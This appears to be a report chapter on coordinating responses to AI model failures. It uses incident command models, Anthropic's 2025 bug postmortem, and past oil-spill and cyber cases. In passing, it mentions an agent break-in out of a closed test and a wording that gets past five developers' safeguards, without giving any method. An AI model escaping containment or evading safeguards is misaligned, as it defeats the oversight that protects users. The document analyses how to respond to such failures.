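Teams dealing with one faulty model are much less independent because the failures they handle share a root cause. Suppose the diagnosis team discovers that the model moves the decimal point only in tables that run across two pages. The notices team can then tell deployers to check those tables instead of every figure. The hospital has far fewer doses to check, and a cloud provider that can't quickly restore the old model might block those tables in the meantime.

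One team's repair can also interfere with another team's work. Once every platform has gone back to the old model, the diagnosis team has no live errors to study unless somebody has kept a working copy of the new model.

The earlier queueing example, with its limit of eight requests an hour, can include this dependence. Suppose each of *n* teams makes one request an hour about its own work, and each pair of teams also brings the commander *q* conflicts an hour. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the commander can manage *n* teams only if

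*n* + *q* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2 ≤ 8.

| How often each pair brings a conflict | Largest span |
|---|---|
| Never | 8 |
| Every four hours | 5 |
| Every two hours | 4 |
| Every hour | 3 |

The rates are invented, but the workable span falls from eight to three without any team needing more decisions about its own work.

The commander can respond by supervising fewer teams or by letting the teams settle more conflicts themselves. If they resolve three out of four conflicts directly, a pair that has a conflict every hour will bring one to the commander only every four hours, and the commander can again supervise five teams instead of three. Teams can talk directly without breaking unity of command, which only restricts who can give them orders.

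Contact between teams takes time too. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a study of organisations made up of AI agents, includes a simple formula for this time. If each line of communication takes a fraction *c* of a member's time and all *n* members talk to one another, each member spends *c*(*n* − 1) of their time communicating. A reporting tree has only *n* − 1 lines, each of which occupies two members, so members spend an average of 2*c*(*n* − 1)/*n* of their time communicating.

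If *c* is 5 per cent, five people who all talk to one another each spend 20 per cent of their time doing so, compared with an average of 8 per cent in a tree. For 12 people, the figures are 55 and about 9 per cent. The averages for the tree understate the load on the person at the top.

In the study's experiments, agent teams that coordinated very little or very heavily scored below average. Small teams did best when they spent 5 to 15 per cent of their working time on coordination, and large teams did best at 15 to 20 per cent. As teams grew, communication between specialists increased more than communication through the agent in charge.

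Another study of AI agents, *When Agents Coordinate* (2026), found that larger teams writing software tended to address everyone at once, which takes fewer messages than private conversations. The number of messages from each agent to each other agent fell from about three in a team of two to 1.27 in a team of eight. Human responders differ too much from software agents for these numbers to apply to them, but five team leaders could likewise use one shared channel instead of ten private ones.

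Human engineers do not always connect related incidents. Ghosh, Grover and colleagues (2024) reported in *Dependency Aware Incident Linking in Large Cloud Systems* that Microsoft's engineers often investigated related incidents separately, which duplicated work and delayed repairs. Incidents that engineers had linked to others typically took longer to resolve than incidents in general, though some of the extra time may reflect harder faults.

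### Three bugs in Claude

The three bugs that degraded Claude in August and September 2025 would have been hard to divide among teams in any of these ways. Anthropic ran Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's graphics chips and Google's TPUs. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) gives the company's account of what went wrong. Sonnet, Opus and Haiku in the table are Claude models.

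| | Routing bug | Text corruption | Compiler bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began | 5 August | 25 August | 25 August |
| Models | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Haiku 3.5; probably some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |
| Hardware | Servers meant for very long inputs; chip not named | Google TPUs | Google TPUs |
| Services | Direct, Amazon, Google | Direct only | Direct only |
| Share of requests | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 at first, 16% in the worst hour | No figure given | No figure given |
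| Repaired | 4 to 18 September | By 2 September | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) |

The routing bug got much worse on 29 August, when Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread work across its servers. About 30 per cent of Claude Code users during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Later messages in the same conversation tended to go there too, so some customers had constant trouble while others had none.

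The text corruption could put Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an English answer. The compiler bug sometimes made Claude discard the most likely next word. This bug appeared or disappeared depending on factors such as whether engineers had debugging tools on, and the same request could fail once and work the next time.

Anthropic told customers that the bugs had produced "different symptoms on different platforms at different rates", InfoQ reported. The complaints contradicted one another and looked like random variation. The company's tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected the increase with that day's server change.

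If Anthropic had given each platform its own team, the Amazon team would have found the routing bug in at most about one in 550 Sonnet 4 requests, and the Google team in fewer than one in 250,000 requests. Both could reasonably have reported that little was wrong, while the team for the direct service dealt with three bugs at once. A team for each model would have been no better, because Sonnet 4 had at least two of the bugs and probably all three. A team for the TPUs would have had two.

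Sonnet 4 also shows how one fault can hide the repair of another. Anthropic had reversed the change that caused the text corruption by 2 September, but didn't start correcting the routing bug until two days later. Anyone who judged the first repair by complaints from Sonnet 4 customers might have concluded that it hadn't worked.

In December 2024 engineers added a workaround for a problem with missing words. They removed it in August 2025, believing that new code had fixed the cause, and exposed the deeper compiler bug that the workaround had been hiding.

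Anthropic was still revising its diagnosis in September, according to its public log. On September 9, it described two unrelated bugs and listed both as resolved. On September 12, it added that one of them had also affected Opus 3. According to McAllister, engineers had noticed that complaints about Opus 3 fit the bug they had already found in Haiku 3.5. A team that makes this kind of finding needs to pass it on to the others quickly.

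Anthropic has not described how it divided its engineers, so nobody can say whether a different arrangement would have found the bugs sooner. Better tests might have helped more than any change to the teams.

Something similar happened the following spring in Claude Code and two related products. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced what looked like one general decline to three separate changes, made on 4 March, 26 March and 16 April. One of them made Claude forget its earlier reasoning, and Anthropic believes it also made customers use up their allowances faster, an apparently unrelated effect. Sorting complaints by resemblance would have grouped the three faults together, while treating the two effects of one fault as separate problems.

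### An organisation for the 10,000 deployers

For the misplaced decimal points, jobs should come first and platforms second. The commander has five direct reports:

- Priya leads diagnosis, with one team reproducing the error, another comparing the two versions of the model and a third testing possible repairs.
- A channels lead has a coordinator for each of the four distribution channels, which are the developer's own service and cloud providers A, B and C. The coordinators find out which version is running and get the old one restored, although at the cloud providers they can only ask.
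- Tom leads customer notices and the support staff who answer replies.
- A harm lead has specialists in medicine, lending and payments, who help deployers find people affected by a wrong figure.
- An evidence lead saves records and a copy of the faulty model, and compares what the other four have found.

In ICS terms, the channels lead runs a branch with four divisions, and the other leads run groups or branches divided by function. At six o'clock on Tuesday the commander was dealing directly with three cloud providers. Now one other person handles all three, which leaves the commander time to settle conflicts between the leads.

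The evidence lead compares findings, which resembles the planning section's work at a fire. A named person should have this job because everyone else has good reason to look at only one part of the problem. Each lead posts in the shared channel every half-hour and before changing anything another team depends on. For example, before provider A restores the old model, its coordinator checks that the evidence lead has saved the records.

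If provider B tries to restore the old model and fails, the commander can create an ICS task force, a mixed team with one leader and shared communications. An engineer from Priya's team would work under B's coordinator until the old model was running, then return.

The 10,000 deployers are outside this organisation. The developer writes one notice, sends it to its 4,000 direct customers and asks each cloud provider to forward it to its own 2,000. The notice gives the faulty version and the times it was live on each channel. From this, a direct customer learns that it should check figures from Monday morning to 17:00 on Tuesday, and a customer of provider C learns that it has nothing to check. The developer also asks anyone who resells the model to pass the notice on. It numbers each notice so that a correction sent at 20:00 clearly replaces the notice sent at 18:00.

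A few deployers do need individual attention. If a hospital reports that a patient has received the wrong dose, the medical specialist should call the hospital, but a shop that has checked its refunds and found them all correct doesn't need a call.

Software might eventually take over some of the comparison. Ghosh and colleagues built a system that links related incidents using their descriptions and a map of service dependencies. It scored 0.96 out of 1 on a measure of accuracy. But it had a map of 610 services inside Microsoft, and the developer has no such map of its deployers. In *ActionNex*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested an AI assistant that recommends what each responder should do next. On eight real outages at Microsoft, about 71 per cent of its recommendations were correct, but it suggested only 53 to 55 per cent of the actions it should have. It missed too many actions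 to replace the evidence lead yet, though it could offer reminders.

### Two faults treated as one

Suppose provider B has a second problem. Since Sunday, a fault in its servers has been cutting the last pages off some long documents before the model reads them. This fault is unrelated to the update, but both cause bad summaries of long documents, so on Tuesday evening everyone assumes there is only one problem.

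| Errors per 10,000 requests, Tuesday 18:00 | Direct | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Old | New | New | Old |
| Misplaced decimal points | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Missing last pages | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| All errors | 0 | 20 | 50 | 0 |

If the responders record only the total, provider B seems to have the worst case of a single fault. Priya's team may spend the evening asking what B did differently when it installed the update. When B goes back to the old model, its errors fall from 50 to 30, so the repair seems to have only partly worked. Somebody may then suspect the old model too, and persuade provider A to delay restoring it.

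The notice would also mislead deployers, because it tells them to look for misplaced decimal points. A hospital that uses provider B would check every number in a patient's summary, find them all correct, and have no reason to look for a drug that was listed on the missing last page. The commander would close the incident once all four channels were running the old model, even though B's servers were still cutting off pages.

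Recording the symptoms separately makes the mistake much easier to spot. At provider B, restoring the old model fixes the misplaced decimal points but not the missing pages. Pages also started going missing on Sunday, before the developer released the update. That is enough to declare a second incident, with its own diagnosis lead and its own test for when it is over. An engineer at provider B should probably lead the diagnosis, since the fault is in B's servers.

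The two responses can still share Tom and the channels lead, because both involve contacting the same people at provider B, and its customers shouldn't receive contradictory notices. Sharing them also makes it easier to notice if the missing pages are related to the update after all. Two completely separate teams might take days to find out.

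## Coordinating organisations that take no orders from one another

At seven o'clock on Tuesday evening, provider B still hasn't answered the developer's request to restore the old model, and the developer's commander can't order it to comply. This raises a natural objection to using ICS for AI companies. A command system needs someone in command, but no one has authority over all the competing companies.

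The Californian fire agencies had nobody in charge of them all either. The seven partners in FIRESCOPE belonged to the federal government, the state, three counties and the city of Los Angeles, and each kept full command within its own jurisdiction. Chase reported in 1980 that the multiagency system "does not have independent operational authority". It was an extension of the agencies' own command and dispatch offices. Even when an agency lent engines to a neighbour, it generally sent its own supervisors with them, and those supervisors took direction from the agency responsible for the fire.

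So the lack of a common boss doesn't rule ICS out. But the fire agencies had other reasons to cooperate, such as duties to the public and agreements to repay one another for help, and AI companies have few of these.

### Sharing command

A unified command has no single commander, as FEMA's *Unified Command* explains. Representatives of several organisations approve the objectives together, and each organisation remains accountable for its own actions. One ordinary ICS organisation works below them, with one chief for operations, one for planning and so on. A crew therefore still gets orders from one supervisor, even if that supervisor's objectives came from three agencies.

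An organisation can help with an incident without sharing command of it. CCAHA separates jurisdictional agencies, which have a legal responsibility to manage the incident, from assisting and cooperating agencies, which supply resources or other help. Government bodies are usually in charge, though private companies can be included in some circumstances.

If members of a unified command disagree, none has a casting vote. In Chase's design, each agency then decided what to do within its own boundaries. This works tolerably well for fires because a county that lets one burn will probably lose its own houses.

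Area command is more hierarchical. FIRESCOPE's *Managing Large Scale Incidents* (2020) describes an area commander who supervises several incident commanders, decides which incident matters most and moves crews and aircraft between incidents. Officials have used it for the Exxon Valdez oil spill, the recovery of the space shuttle Columbia and a golf tournament. Incident commanders may disagree with the priorities but have to work within them, even if that means changing their own plans. Issues that the area commander can't settle go to the agency heads who granted the commander's authority.

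A multiagency coordination group, or MAC group, doesn't command anyone. According to FEMA's *MAC Group Definition and Composition*, its members are typically the heads, or people they appoint, of organisations that are affected by an incident and have committed resources to it. Businesses and voluntary organisations can join.

| | Unified command | Area command | MAC group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Organisations responsible for the incident | One area commander, above several incident commanders | Senior people from affected organisations |
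| What it decides | Objectives for one response | Priorities and resources across incidents | Policy and priorities for scarce resources |
| When people disagree | They keep negotiating, or each decides within its own jurisdiction | The area commander decides, or takes the issue to the agency heads | They have to find a cooperative decision |
| Possible use for AI | One developer and its cloud providers | One developer with several incidents | Several developers with the same weakness |

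Area command would suit Anthropic if it had another month like August 2025, with three bugs in the same family of models. Its chief executive could appoint someone to supervise three commanders and decide which bug got the scarce engineers. But the arrangement can't extend to Anthropic's competitors, because nobody can appoint an area commander over all of them. FIRESCOPE has a version for several jurisdictions, called unified area command, but every jurisdiction has to be represented in it, so they would still have to agree.

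To handle the misplaced decimal points, the developer and its three cloud providers could form a unified command of four people. They might agree to restore the old model on all four channels by midnight and to send one notice.

Suppose provider B objects because it has already given the servers that ran the old model to other customers and doesn't want to take them back before morning. The other three can't outvote B about B's own servers. They could accept a smaller objective, in which B blocks long documents overnight, or ask the companies' senior executives to talk. If B's executives also refuse and B does nothing, its 2,000 customers will keep getting about 17 wrong figures an hour.

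This would also happen under Chase's boundary rule. But a county that fails to fight a fire suffers much of the damage itself, while if B waits until morning, the damage falls mainly on its customers' patients, borrowers and shoppers.

A MAC group has influence over firefighters despite its lack of authority. If five fires need the same air tanker, the group's ranking largely determines which one gets it. FIRESCOPE's coordination centre kept track of individual air tankers, helicopters and specialist crews for this reason. AI companies have no comparable pool of shared equipment, so a MAC group of developers would have to rely mostly on information and persuasion. The companies could create a small pool by setting aside computing capacity for customers whose usual provider can't run a safe version of a model. Provider B might then be able to restore the old model on somebody else's servers.

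### Why the fire agencies cooperated

Chase's report is full of administrative detail that is easy to skip, but much of the cooperation depended on it.

The design required agencies to use ICS every day, including on small fires they handled alone. Otherwise their staff would have to learn two systems and switch between them as a fire grew, which is about the worst time to switch. All the agencies were to use the same standards for training and experience. The coordination centre would record who was qualified for which job and keep accounts of the help it arranged, so that agencies could repay one another under their aid agreements. Local requests under existing mutual aid agreements didn't have to go through the centre.

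Chase expected the centre to have about 14 staff, roughly half employed by FIRESCOPE and the rest on rotation from the agencies. The participating agencies paid for the centre and supplied its board of directors. They had some reason to think it was worth the money, since a preliminary estimate put the savings at more than 15 per cent of the combined annual cost of fire protection and wildfire losses.

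| | Fire agencies | AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Public duty | To protect people and property in a defined area | Mostly duties to customers and shareholders, with some legal duties to report |
| Prior agreements | Written agreements on command and aid | Supply contracts, plus some voluntary information sharing |
| Common training | The same courses, terms and qualifications | Similar habits at many software companies, but no shared qualification |
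| Mutual aid | Crews and engines that can work at a neighbour's fire | Engineers who usually can't log in to another company's systems |
| Reimbursement | Agreed terms and central accounts | No general scheme |

Developers are better prepared to coordinate with cloud providers than with deployers. A developer and a cloud provider have a contract, engineers who already know each other and a strong commercial interest in staying on good terms. Many of their staff have learned some descendant of ICS, such as Google's or PagerDuty's. A hospital that deploys software bought from a reseller may have no contact with the developer.

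The number of agreements is also a problem. If *n* organisations each sign a separate agreement with every other, they need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 of them. Five developers and three cloud providers would need 28, whereas one common agreement needs only eight signatures. Ten thousand deployers would need nearly 50 million separate agreements, so another body, perhaps a hospital association or a bank regulator, would have to represent them.

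Mutual aid is harder to copy than an agreement. A fire engine from Ventura can pump water in Los Angeles, but an engineer from provider A would need an account, security clearance and several days of explanation before being useful on provider B's servers. B may not want a competitor's employee there anyway. A could offer more modest help, such as the instructions it used to restore the old model or a list of test documents that reliably trigger the error.

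Reimbursement may matter more than it first appears. Suppose that restoring the old model tonight would cost provider B $40,000 in overtime and disruption. It would save B $25,000 in complaints and refunds, and save B's customers and the people they serve $200,000. Restoring the model is plainly worth it overall, but B would lose $15,000 by doing so. If *b* is B's own benefit, *c* is its cost and *r* is what the others pay it, B has a financial reason to act when

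*b* + *r* ≥ *c*.

A payment of $15,000 is enough. The numbers are invented, and B would also consider other things, such as its reputation and the risk of being sued. It might exaggerate its costs if the companies had to negotiate them during the incident. Fire agencies avoid much of that negotiation because their aid agreements already cover reimbursement.

The Californian agencies accepted the basic concepts in writing in 1974, but even with public duties and federal research money, they did not settle on the layout of the radio system or the standards for processing data during the research. They found it easier to agree on common terms and a common organisation than on common equipment. AI companies will probably find the same, and could agree on what to call an incident and whom to contact long before they let one another search their logs.

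### What field studies found

In 2001 Gregory Bigley and Karlene Roberts published a study of how one fire department used ICS. They wanted to know how a bureaucratic system with fixed roles and ranks could cope with fires that kept changing. They built their explanation from what they found in the department instead of testing an existing theory.

The study found that three things made ICS work. Firefighters could quickly change the organisation by adding or closing roles and by letting whoever had the relevant expertise make decisions. They had some freedom to improvise, within limits that everybody understood. They also worked hard to keep a shared picture of what was happening. All of this is easier for people who have trained in the same department for years, so the study shows how well ICS can work in favourable conditions but gives little evidence of how it would work among strangers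 from rival companies.

Buck, Trainor and Aguirre (2006), in *A Critical Evaluation of the Incident Command System and NIMS*, used several kinds of evidence to study nine disasters to which FEMA had sent its urban search and rescue teams. They found that ICS worked best when the people using it belonged to a community, when the work was routine for them, and when there was little need for new groups or ways of doing things. They concluded that ICS is only a partial solution, and that the federal attempt to make it the organising principle for all disasters would probably not succeed as intended.

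Search and rescue teams mostly go to large disasters, so the nine cases may make ICS look less effective than it is in routine incidents. The conditions are still useful for AI. An outage at a cloud provider meets them fairly well, since the engineers deal with outages regularly and often with the same colleagues. But nobody routinely handles a model that has started giving wrong doses, and the pharmacist, the cloud engineer and the developer's researcher who would have to respond together have probably never met.

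In a 2009 paper, Donald Moynihan compared five emergency responses: the 1993 Laguna Beach fires, the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, the 2001 attack on the Pentagon, a poultry disease outbreak in 2002 and 2003, and Hurricane Katrina in 2005. He found that ICS remained a network even when the organisation chart showed a hierarchy. Organisations shared authority and sometimes fought over it, and coordination was harder when more of them were involved. They had to rely partly on trust to coordinate where formal control was not enough.

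Responses under ICS had very different results at the Pentagon on 9/11 and after Hurricane Katrina. At the Pentagon, the local fire department led the response, alongside the FBI, the military and crews from neighbouring counties. The 9/11 Commission gave much of the credit to relationships the responders had built before the attack. When Katrina struck, ICS had been federal doctrine for over a year, but federal command centres had overlapping roles, and the White House's own review, quoted in *Lessons We Don't Learn*, found that deployed staff often lacked "even a basic understanding" of ICS.

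But Katrina was also far larger than the Pentagon attack, and it flooded the responders' own stations and radio systems. Five cases that differ in so many ways can't show how much of the difference came from trust, but they make it doubtful that giving everybody the same organisation chart is enough.

Some trust can develop quickly. A team of New York firefighters went to New Orleans after Katrina, and on 6 September more than 160 of them fought nine major fires there. The trade magazine Fire Engineering reported that fighting these fires helped the two departments trust each other, and that they then set up a unified command. They built this trust by working side by side for a day, though it helped that both groups already had firefighting skills.

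*The evolution of shortcomings in Incident Command System* argues that the national version of ICS merged or dropped jobs from the Californian original without making sure that somebody still did the work. Sharing information and planning beyond the next shift suffered most. An AI response across several companies would need these jobs most, so a developer that copies ICS would do better to look at the Californian manuals than at a simplified chart.

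### An oil spill, a hacked update and a worm

Companies and governments have already worked together on failures that no single organisation could repair. The three cases below range from a company under federal direction to a group with no legal authority.

| | Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | SolarWinds, 2020–21 | Conficker, 2008 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | A federal coordinator could direct the company responsible | Each agency kept its own powers, and few of them covered private companies | None; members volunteered |
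| Size | More than 45,000 responders at the peak | About 18,000 organisations received the hacked update | Millions of infected computers |
| Result | The company capped the well after 87 days | Investigators identified nine federal agencies and about 100 companies as victims | The group blocked most of the worm's control addresses |
| Main failure | Bad early estimates and disputes with local officials | Slow information sharing and missing records | Millions of computers stayed infected |

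On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 people, and oil began to pour out of BP's well on the sea floor. American law made BP pay for the clean-up and put a federal coordinator from the Coast Guard in charge. BP joined the unified command, and its employees worked in the same organisation as the officials supervising them.

This arrangement was uncomfortable but reasonable, because BP had the engineers, underwater robots and knowledge of the well that the government lacked. The presidential commission on the spill found that officials were at first unable to meaningfully supervise BP's attempts to stop the flow. For about a month, the official estimate of the leak was 5,000 barrels a day. Government scientists later put the early rate at about 62,000, roughly 12 times as high. An error that large makes it difficult to plan how to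 plug a well.

State and local officials were unhappy for another reason. They were used to hurricanes, in which states lead and the federal government helps, but the oil spill plan put the federal government in charge. Louisiana wanted to build long sand barriers offshore, but many of the experts the government consulted doubted they would work. The Coast Guard approved some of them under heavy political pressure, and BP agreed to pay. According to the commission, the barriers cost about $220 million and collected at most about 1,000 barrels of oil. So even with a clear legal chain of command, an angry member with enough political support could change the plan.

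An AI developer would be in much the same position as BP. It would have the best engineers for the job, but also reasons to hope that the damage was small. A government that wanted to direct the response to an AI failure would need people in the first week who could check the developer's error rate for themselves.

In 2020 hackers working for Russia's foreign intelligence service put hidden code into an update for Orion, SolarWinds' network-monitoring program. About 18,000 customers received the update, and the hackers chose a small number of them to break into further. The security company FireEye discovered the operation in December, months after it started, while investigating a break-in to its own systems.

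The White House set up a unified coordination group under a 2016 presidential directive on serious cyber incidents. The FBI led the investigation, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helped victims repair their systems, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence handled intelligence, with support from the National Security Agency. Under the directive, joining such a group doesn't change an agency's legal powers. CISA used its existing powers to order civilian federal agencies to disconnect Orion, but it could only advise the thousands of private companies that had it.

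This is the closest of the three cases to a faulty model update, because one supplier sent the same fault to thousands of customers. Only about 0.6 per cent of those who received the update are known to have suffered further break-ins, so much of the work was finding out who had been harmed. The decimal-point response involves a similar task, because 10,000 deployers were exposed and an unknown number of them acted on a wrong figure.

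The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the response in 2022. Agencies told it that having one place to communicate with each other and with companies had helped. But sharing information between agencies was often slow and difficult, and some agencies had kept too few records for investigators to work out what the hackers had done. Deployers have another reason to record which version of a model they are using, because a coordination group can't recover logs that nobody saved.

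In November 2008 a worm called Conficker began to spread through a flaw in Windows. Every day, each infected computer generated a list of 250 web addresses and checked them for instructions. Its creators had to register only one of the addresses to send orders to millions of machines, but anyone who worked out the list could register the addresses first.

Security researchers started doing that, some with their own credit cards. In February 2009 Microsoft and more than a dozen other organisations announced what became the Conficker Working Group, which included competing security companies, universities and the firms that run internet address registries. Nobody could order anyone else to take part. Conficker's creators soon released a version that, from 1 April, would generate 50,000 addresses a day across more than 100 national and other registries. The group had a few weeks to persuade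 all those registries to block the addresses, and it mostly succeeded.

The worm's creators partly got round the blocking, because the new version also let infected computers pass instructions directly to one another. In April the creators used this to install spam software and fake antivirus programs, but they never launched the large attack that many people had feared. A later review funded by the Department of Homeland Security counted the blocking as the group's main success and the clean-up as its main failure. Millions of computers were still infected, because each owner had to install Microsoft's repair and remove the worm.

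Blocking needed the cooperation of about 100 registries, each of which could protect a great many computers at once, while cleaning up needed millions of separate decisions by people who often didn't know they had a problem. Correcting the misplaced decimal points is more like blocking, since four sellers can restore the old model for nearly everyone. Fixing a weakness in a model whose weights are public is more like cleaning up, and a voluntary group should expect to do badly at it.

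Conficker also shows that competitors can cooperate well without a commander, at least for a few months. But they were all fighting the same worm, and none of them had created it. Microsoft had written the flawed software, but it had released a patch before the worm appeared. In an AI failure, the company with the most useful information may also have the most to lose by sharing it.

### Two proposals for AI

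In *The Crowd in the Machine*, Simon (2026) thinks that the July break-in and an earlier incident with OpenAI's agents exposed poor coordination among the responsible organisations as well as misbehaviour by the agents. The public learned about the two incidents late and unevenly. OpenAI has since published a proposal for disclosing such behaviour, but Simon points out that this is a framework one company wrote for itself, not a standard that all the affected organisations have accepted.

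Simon proposes a procedure that laboratories, cloud providers and regulators would write by consensus. It would have three parts:

- a common definition of an incident that organisations must report
- a preserved record of the evidence
- agreed terms on which outsiders can examine that record

The model for this kind of coordination is a procedure for using social media in emergencies, which Simon helped develop from the views of independent responders. Israeli and Jordanian responders tried such coordination in a simulated earthquake. If people from two countries with a difficult history could coordinate, rival companies might too.

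That precedent is encouraging but limited. The Israeli and Jordanian responders both wanted to rescue people from a simulated earthquake that neither side had caused. A developer that has to preserve evidence of its own mistake may be helping people sue it. Simon also works for Microsoft, which would be bound by the procedure as a cloud provider and a developer. This gives Simon practical knowledge and an obvious commercial interest.

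Requiring consensus also tends to strip a procedure of its most demanding clauses, probably including the definition of a reportable incident. If each of eight organisations independently has a 90 per cent chance of accepting a given clause, the chance that all eight accept it is 0.9^8, or about 43 per cent. Real organisations influence one another, so this figure is only a rough guide.

The procedure Simon describes is mainly for finding out what happened and telling people about it. It would have helped OpenAI and Hugging Face compare notes in July. It would help less on Tuesday evening, when the commander needs provider B to restore the old model, because it doesn't cover who must act, how soon, or who pays.

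**Finders, a coordinator and defenders.** Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, goes further into the response itself. The proposal borrows from banking regulation after the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators began to watch for risks building up across many banks at once, and from an earlier scheme for warning about dangerous AI capabilities. Reports would pass through three sets of people:

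1. Finders notice a problem. They include developers' own testers, outside researchers and government evaluators.
2. A government coordinator judges how serious each report is and checks whether it resembles reports from other developers.
3. Defenders work out what to do. There would be separate groups for cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, loss of control, and stolen or sabotaged models.

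The defenders would have plans ready for measures such as isolating a network, cancelling access and warning others. Each group would include government evaluators, outside experts and staff on rotation from the developers, who would have to recuse themselves when they had a conflict of interest. Mehta suggests that in the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, could receive the reports, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could assess them.

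The coordinator is the most valuable part because, with reports from several developers, it could notice within days that the same method gets past the safeguards of rival models. Mehta would have it treat a method's success against two or more developers in the same reporting period as a warning signal. It would also track what the developers have in common, such as training data, cloud providers and outside tools. Responders lacked this information in the decimal-point example.

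To help decide which reports are most urgent, the coordinator would estimate how much damage a model could do:

ECAR = *C* × *A* × *R*.

ECAR stands for "effective compute-at-risk". *C* is the effective compute used to train the model. *A* and *R* both run from 0 to 1. *A* measures how freely the model can act compared with the most autonomous system so far, and *R* measures how many users and other systems the model can reach compared with the most widely used model.

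Suppose two equally capable models both have *C* = 100 and *A* = 0.9. One in wide use, with *R* = 0.5, scores 45, while one in a closed test, with *R* = 0.001, scores 0.09. The July break-in began with a model in a closed test, so the formula would have given it a very low score shortly before it got out. Mehta anticipates this problem, and would set a minimum *R* for highly capable models and recalculate the score whenever a model's reach changed. With a minimum of 0.05, the test model would score 4.5, still only a tenth of the other model's score, and the recalculation depends on somebody noticing the change. In May, OpenAI's staff saw agents reaching the internet but did not grasp how much it mattered.

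Mehta's list of finders also leaves out the victims of an incident. Hugging Face, the first company to report the July break-in publicly, would not have been on it. Any real version of the scheme should accept reports from victims, even when they can't fill in most of the form.

A group independent of a developer can recommend that the developer isolate its network, but somebody at the developer has to do it. Mehta acknowledges that neither of the two American agencies can require AI incident reports or enforce a response. The scheme would start as a voluntary pilot, and it assumes that the big developers will comply. Until a law gives the coordinator more power, it would be roughly a MAC group with better information.

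With more power, a government could use the reports to watch what developers were building or to punish companies it disliked. Mehta suggests legal limits on how officials use the reports, an oversight board, and powers that expire unless lawmakers renew them. Reports would leave out model weights and users' data. These safeguards matter for the response too, because developers will report late and say as little as possible if they fear the coordinator.

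The scheme covers only systems that developers use internally, at least at first. It would therefore apply to the July break-in but not to the misplaced decimal points, which came from a released model. Nobody has tested the scheme, but Mehta proposes exercises to compare it with current practice by measuring how quickly people assess a report, how long an intruder remains in a system and how many organisations adopt the repair. The number adopting the repair is probably the most important measure, given what happened with Conficker.

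### One weakness, five developers

Suppose a researcher finds a way of wording requests that gets past the safeguards of five developers' models. Each developer appoints a commander for its own repair. Each also sends one senior person to a small coordinating group, which passes on the researcher's test requests, tracks who has finished and chooses a date for warning the public.

By Friday four of the developers have repaired their models, but the fifth needs two more weeks. If the group publishes on Friday, deployers that run their own copies of a model can start protecting themselves, but attackers will learn how to get past the fifth developer's safeguards. If it waits, an attacker may find the weakness independently while thousands of deployers know nothing about it.

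The other four could explain how they made their repairs, or lend the fifth developer a filter that catches the suspicious wording until its own repair is ready. A cloud provider that hosts several of the models might be able to install the filter for all of them. Such help is the companies' closest equivalent to sending a fire engine across the county line, and it could cut the two weeks to a few days. If the fifth developer refuses, the other four can publish or wait, but they can't repair its model.

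## Who can order action, and what competitors may share

By Tuesday evening, the developer and two of its cloud providers have agreed to restore the old model, but provider B hasn't. The others can plead with B's executives, but whether anybody can force B to act depends largely on where its customers are and what its contracts allow. As of December 2026, no AI law in the European Union or the United States puts an official in command of the response.

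### Four powers

People who want governments to "take charge" of AI incidents may have any of four powers in mind. In the decimal-point example, they would work like this:

- With the power to be told, an authority gets a report that B's customers are receiving wrong figures.
- With the power to investigate, it can demand B's logs or test the model itself.
- With the power to order a restriction or withdrawal, it can make the developer or B stop supplying the new version.
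- With the power to direct the response, it can tell provider A to lend B some servers, and tell the hospital to recheck Tuesday morning's doses before anything else.

Only the power to direct a response resembles incident command. A health inspector can close a restaurant that is making people ill but does not direct the response, so someone else has to find the customers and get them to hospital.

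| | Be told | Investigate | Order restriction or withdrawal | Direct the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (largest general-purpose models) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Through the attorney general | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Yes | Through state officials | No | No |
| White House accord | No published duty | Auditors hired by the companies | No | No |
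| Supply contracts | Sometimes | Sometimes | A supplier can suspend its own service | No |

Even the power to require incident reports is uncommon. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from the World Internet Conference, an international body based in Beijing, assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 per cent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. The assessment relied on public information, so it may have missed confidential arrangements.

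### The European Union

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Under Article 55, the developer must report serious incidents, and possible ways to correct them, to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". This duty began on 2 August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market.

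A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death; serious harm to someone's health, property or the environment; a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The tenfold refund for a kettle clearly doesn't qualify. The wrong dose would qualify if it made a patient seriously ill, but probably not if a nurse noticed the error before the patient took it.

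"Without undue delay" is vague, so the EU's code of practice for these models sets deadlines for the first report, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved.

| What happened | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

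The code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. A developer that hasn't signed still has the duty in the Act.

If the developer learns on Tuesday that a patient has become seriously ill, it has until the Wednesday two weeks later to report this, 13 days after the response is due to end. A report filed by then would give regulators a reasonable record of what went wrong, but it would come too late to help B's other customers on Tuesday night.

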